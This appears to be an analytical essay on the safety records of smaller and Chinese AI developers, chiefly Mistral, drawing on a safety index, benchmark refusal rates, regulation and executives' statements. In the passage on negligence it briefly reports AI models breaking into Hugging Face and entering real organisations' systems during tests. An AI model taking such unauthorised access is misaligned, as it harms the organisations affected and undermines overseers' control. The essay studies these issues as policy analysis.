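Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, compared with 94% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its previous flagship, Large 3, refused only 21% of AIR-Bench's requests about cyberattacks and other operational risks. The two tests differ, and Mistral ran the newer one itself, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. If most of the improvement is real, Mistral made it in less than a year while still a small developer.

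Selling to businesses should encourage disclosure, because a customer such as a bank can demand answers before it signs a contract. That may partly explain why Writer and AI21 Labs did so well on the transparency index, but Mistral, which builds custom AI tools for companies, did badly. Customers mostly ask about risks to themselves. Mensch's pitch, as Stan (2026) describes it in *Mistral CEO*, is that closed providers keep their customers' data and compete with them. A manufacturer has good reason to care about that, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger attack somebody else.

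### What Chinese rules cover

Chinese developers have binding duties that Western scorecards can easily miss. According to the Future of Life Institute's guide for its reviewers, companies must file their algorithms with regulators, assess a service's security before launch, label AI-generated content, keep records of where training data came from, and make models refuse certain requests. Penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service or revoke a licence. A national standard sets out how to do the security assessment. It is officially voluntary, but companies follow it because regulators use it to judge whether they have obeyed the law.

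A Chinese company can therefore do a lot of safety work that it reports to a regulator but never publishes on its website. The institute accepts that this may partly explain why such companies make few voluntary commitments. It also says it is unclear whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and standards, which are common in China. The question is reasonable because four American labs have weakened their pledges to pause development.

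The institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks, which count most in the scorecards, or sets out how to assess them. If the rules shape companies' behavior, Chinese developers should do better on everyday harms than on catastrophic risks, as Z.ai and Alibaba did. DeepSeek, under the same rules, did badly on both.

The reviewers called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity". That is harsh on companies under a strict regulator, but reasonable as long as the regulator has no rules for frontier AI. DeepSeek has since shown that a Chinese developer can go further, by paying for Concordia AI's tests of V4 Pro. Chinese rules also can't explain why a French company has the lowest score in the index or why an American one got a failing grade.

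### What the leaders believe

Mensch has held much the same view of his company's responsibilities since it was a few months old. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) quotes him comparing a model to a programming language, which people can use to write ordinary software or malware. He said responsibility for safe distribution "lies with the application maker", and that Mistral should supply tools to help. The company's first model had no moderation and would explain how to make a bomb, which Mensch said "was not a mistake".

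Mistral has since supplied such tools. In August 2026 it released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks content for safety problems. Developers can write their own rules for it in plain language, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral dévoile un modèle ouvert pour contrôler les contenus générés par l'IA*. Mensch told CNBC that companies need systems to contain AI agents, and that Mistral gives its business customers ways to monitor theirs. This division of labour works when a company wants its own chatbot to be safe, but not when a user wants to do harm, because that user is also the application maker and can leave the filter out.

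Mensch is much more dismissive of his rivals' warnings. franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reports that in June he again accused OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking regulation to hold back competitors, and called their warnings "marketing de la peur" (marketing through fear). In September he said the American debate about safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly quotes Uljan Sharka, who runs the European developer Domyn, calling the two companies' message "a big lie".

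The charge of negligence has some substance. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic admitted that its models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking just before its share sale. But if anything, evidence that the leading companies are careless suggests that the dangers are real rather than invented.

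OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before Mensch's CNBC interview, saying that the model did not meet its safety standards. That decision is also hard to reconcile with the claim that safety talk is only a sales tactic, because scrapping a product is costly. California's revenue test spares small companies most of the law's duties, so the law does little to protect large companies from smaller competitors. Mensch has a stronger case in Europe, where the AI Act has no revenue test for general-purpose models.

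Meta is a rough test of how much leaders matter, because its attitude changed while its wealth did not. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a leadership reshuffle, and the company rose from sixth place to fourth. But its grade improved only from D to D+, and new laws were pushing it in the same direction, so the effect of the new leadership may be small. Leaders' statements are also not always a reliable guide. Elon Musk of xAI personally supported SB 1047, a proposed Californian safety law, yet the reviewers found a gap between his statements and his company's conduct.

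The index also counts leaders' opinions in its scores. One of its 37 indicators covers whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and another covers whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Mensch's views therefore directly lower Mistral's score, whatever their effect on its engineering. Mistral also did poorly on all four sets of safety benchmarks, which don't score opinions.

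### Work that the scorecards miss

Some small developers probably do more than they publish. Mistral has committed to assessing the models it hosts for their potential to produce child sexual abuse material, using methods such as adversarial testing or gradual release. A tracker of frameworks for catastrophic risks would not count this safety work. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* explains that the code also requires developers of systemic-risk models to give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it, but outsiders would see only a summary of the company's measures.

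The index's overall score is the average of six areas, and Mistral got a D- for information sharing, worth 0.7 points. If it published enough to match Anthropic's B+ there, worth 3.3, its overall score would rise by about 0.43, to 0.76, which would put it ahead of DeepSeek and xAI but still behind Z.ai and Alibaba. Publishing more could also raise its scores in the other five areas by giving reviewers something to grade, but only if the company had good practices to describe.

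The reviewers credited Z.ai, a small developer that did answer, with being more open than other Chinese companies. It still barely beat Alibaba, which hadn't answered, partly because Z.ai's answers included bad news, such as the lack of outside testing of GLM-5. When small developers don't answer, reviewers miss some of their good work but may also miss gaps.

Publishing a safety document also doesn't guarantee that a developer will act on it. xAI's framework sets danger thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach of them to a release decision. The reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI would look better than Z.ai on a tracker of published documents, although Z.ai has at least described what it would do in an emergency.

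### Money, rules, measures and pressure

If cost is the obstacle, governments or foundations could pay for shared testing, particularly tests that need biologists or security specialists. Small developers then wouldn't each need to hire a full team to learn what their models can do. Funders would have to tie the money to specific tests, because xAI's example suggests that a richer company doesn't automatically spend more on safety.

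Mistral wants proportionate rules. Its playbook proposes a single EU compliance website with simpler templates and partly pre-filled forms, and an exemption for companies that have met an equivalent requirement under another law. These changes would save time without removing any safeguards. Mistral also wants the EU to define its systemic-risk thresholds more clearly, which would help regulators too. But it proposes that new rules not apply until the relevant standards and guidelines are ready, which could delay safety duties for years if the standards ran late. Rules that become stricter as a model becomes more capable, as in METR's template, would be a better way to spare small companies than revenue-based exemptions.

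Different business models call for different measures. A scorecard could stop marking open-weight developers on customer monitoring and give more weight to tests before release, gradual release and safeguards that resist tampering. It could also credit Chinese companies for the security assessments they have filed, if the companies let reviewers see those assessments. Open-weight developers might still not score higher, since the evidence on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral is also poor on outside testing and tamper resistance.

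These changes would have little effect on a company whose leaders think the danger is exaggerated. Customers could press it by requiring independent test results in large contracts, but they have little incentive to do so for harms that fall on other people. Regulators are better placed to press it. If one of Mistral's models meets the EU's definition of systemic risk, the company has to assess and reduce the danger whether or not Mensch believes in it, and the Commission can fine the company if it doesn't.
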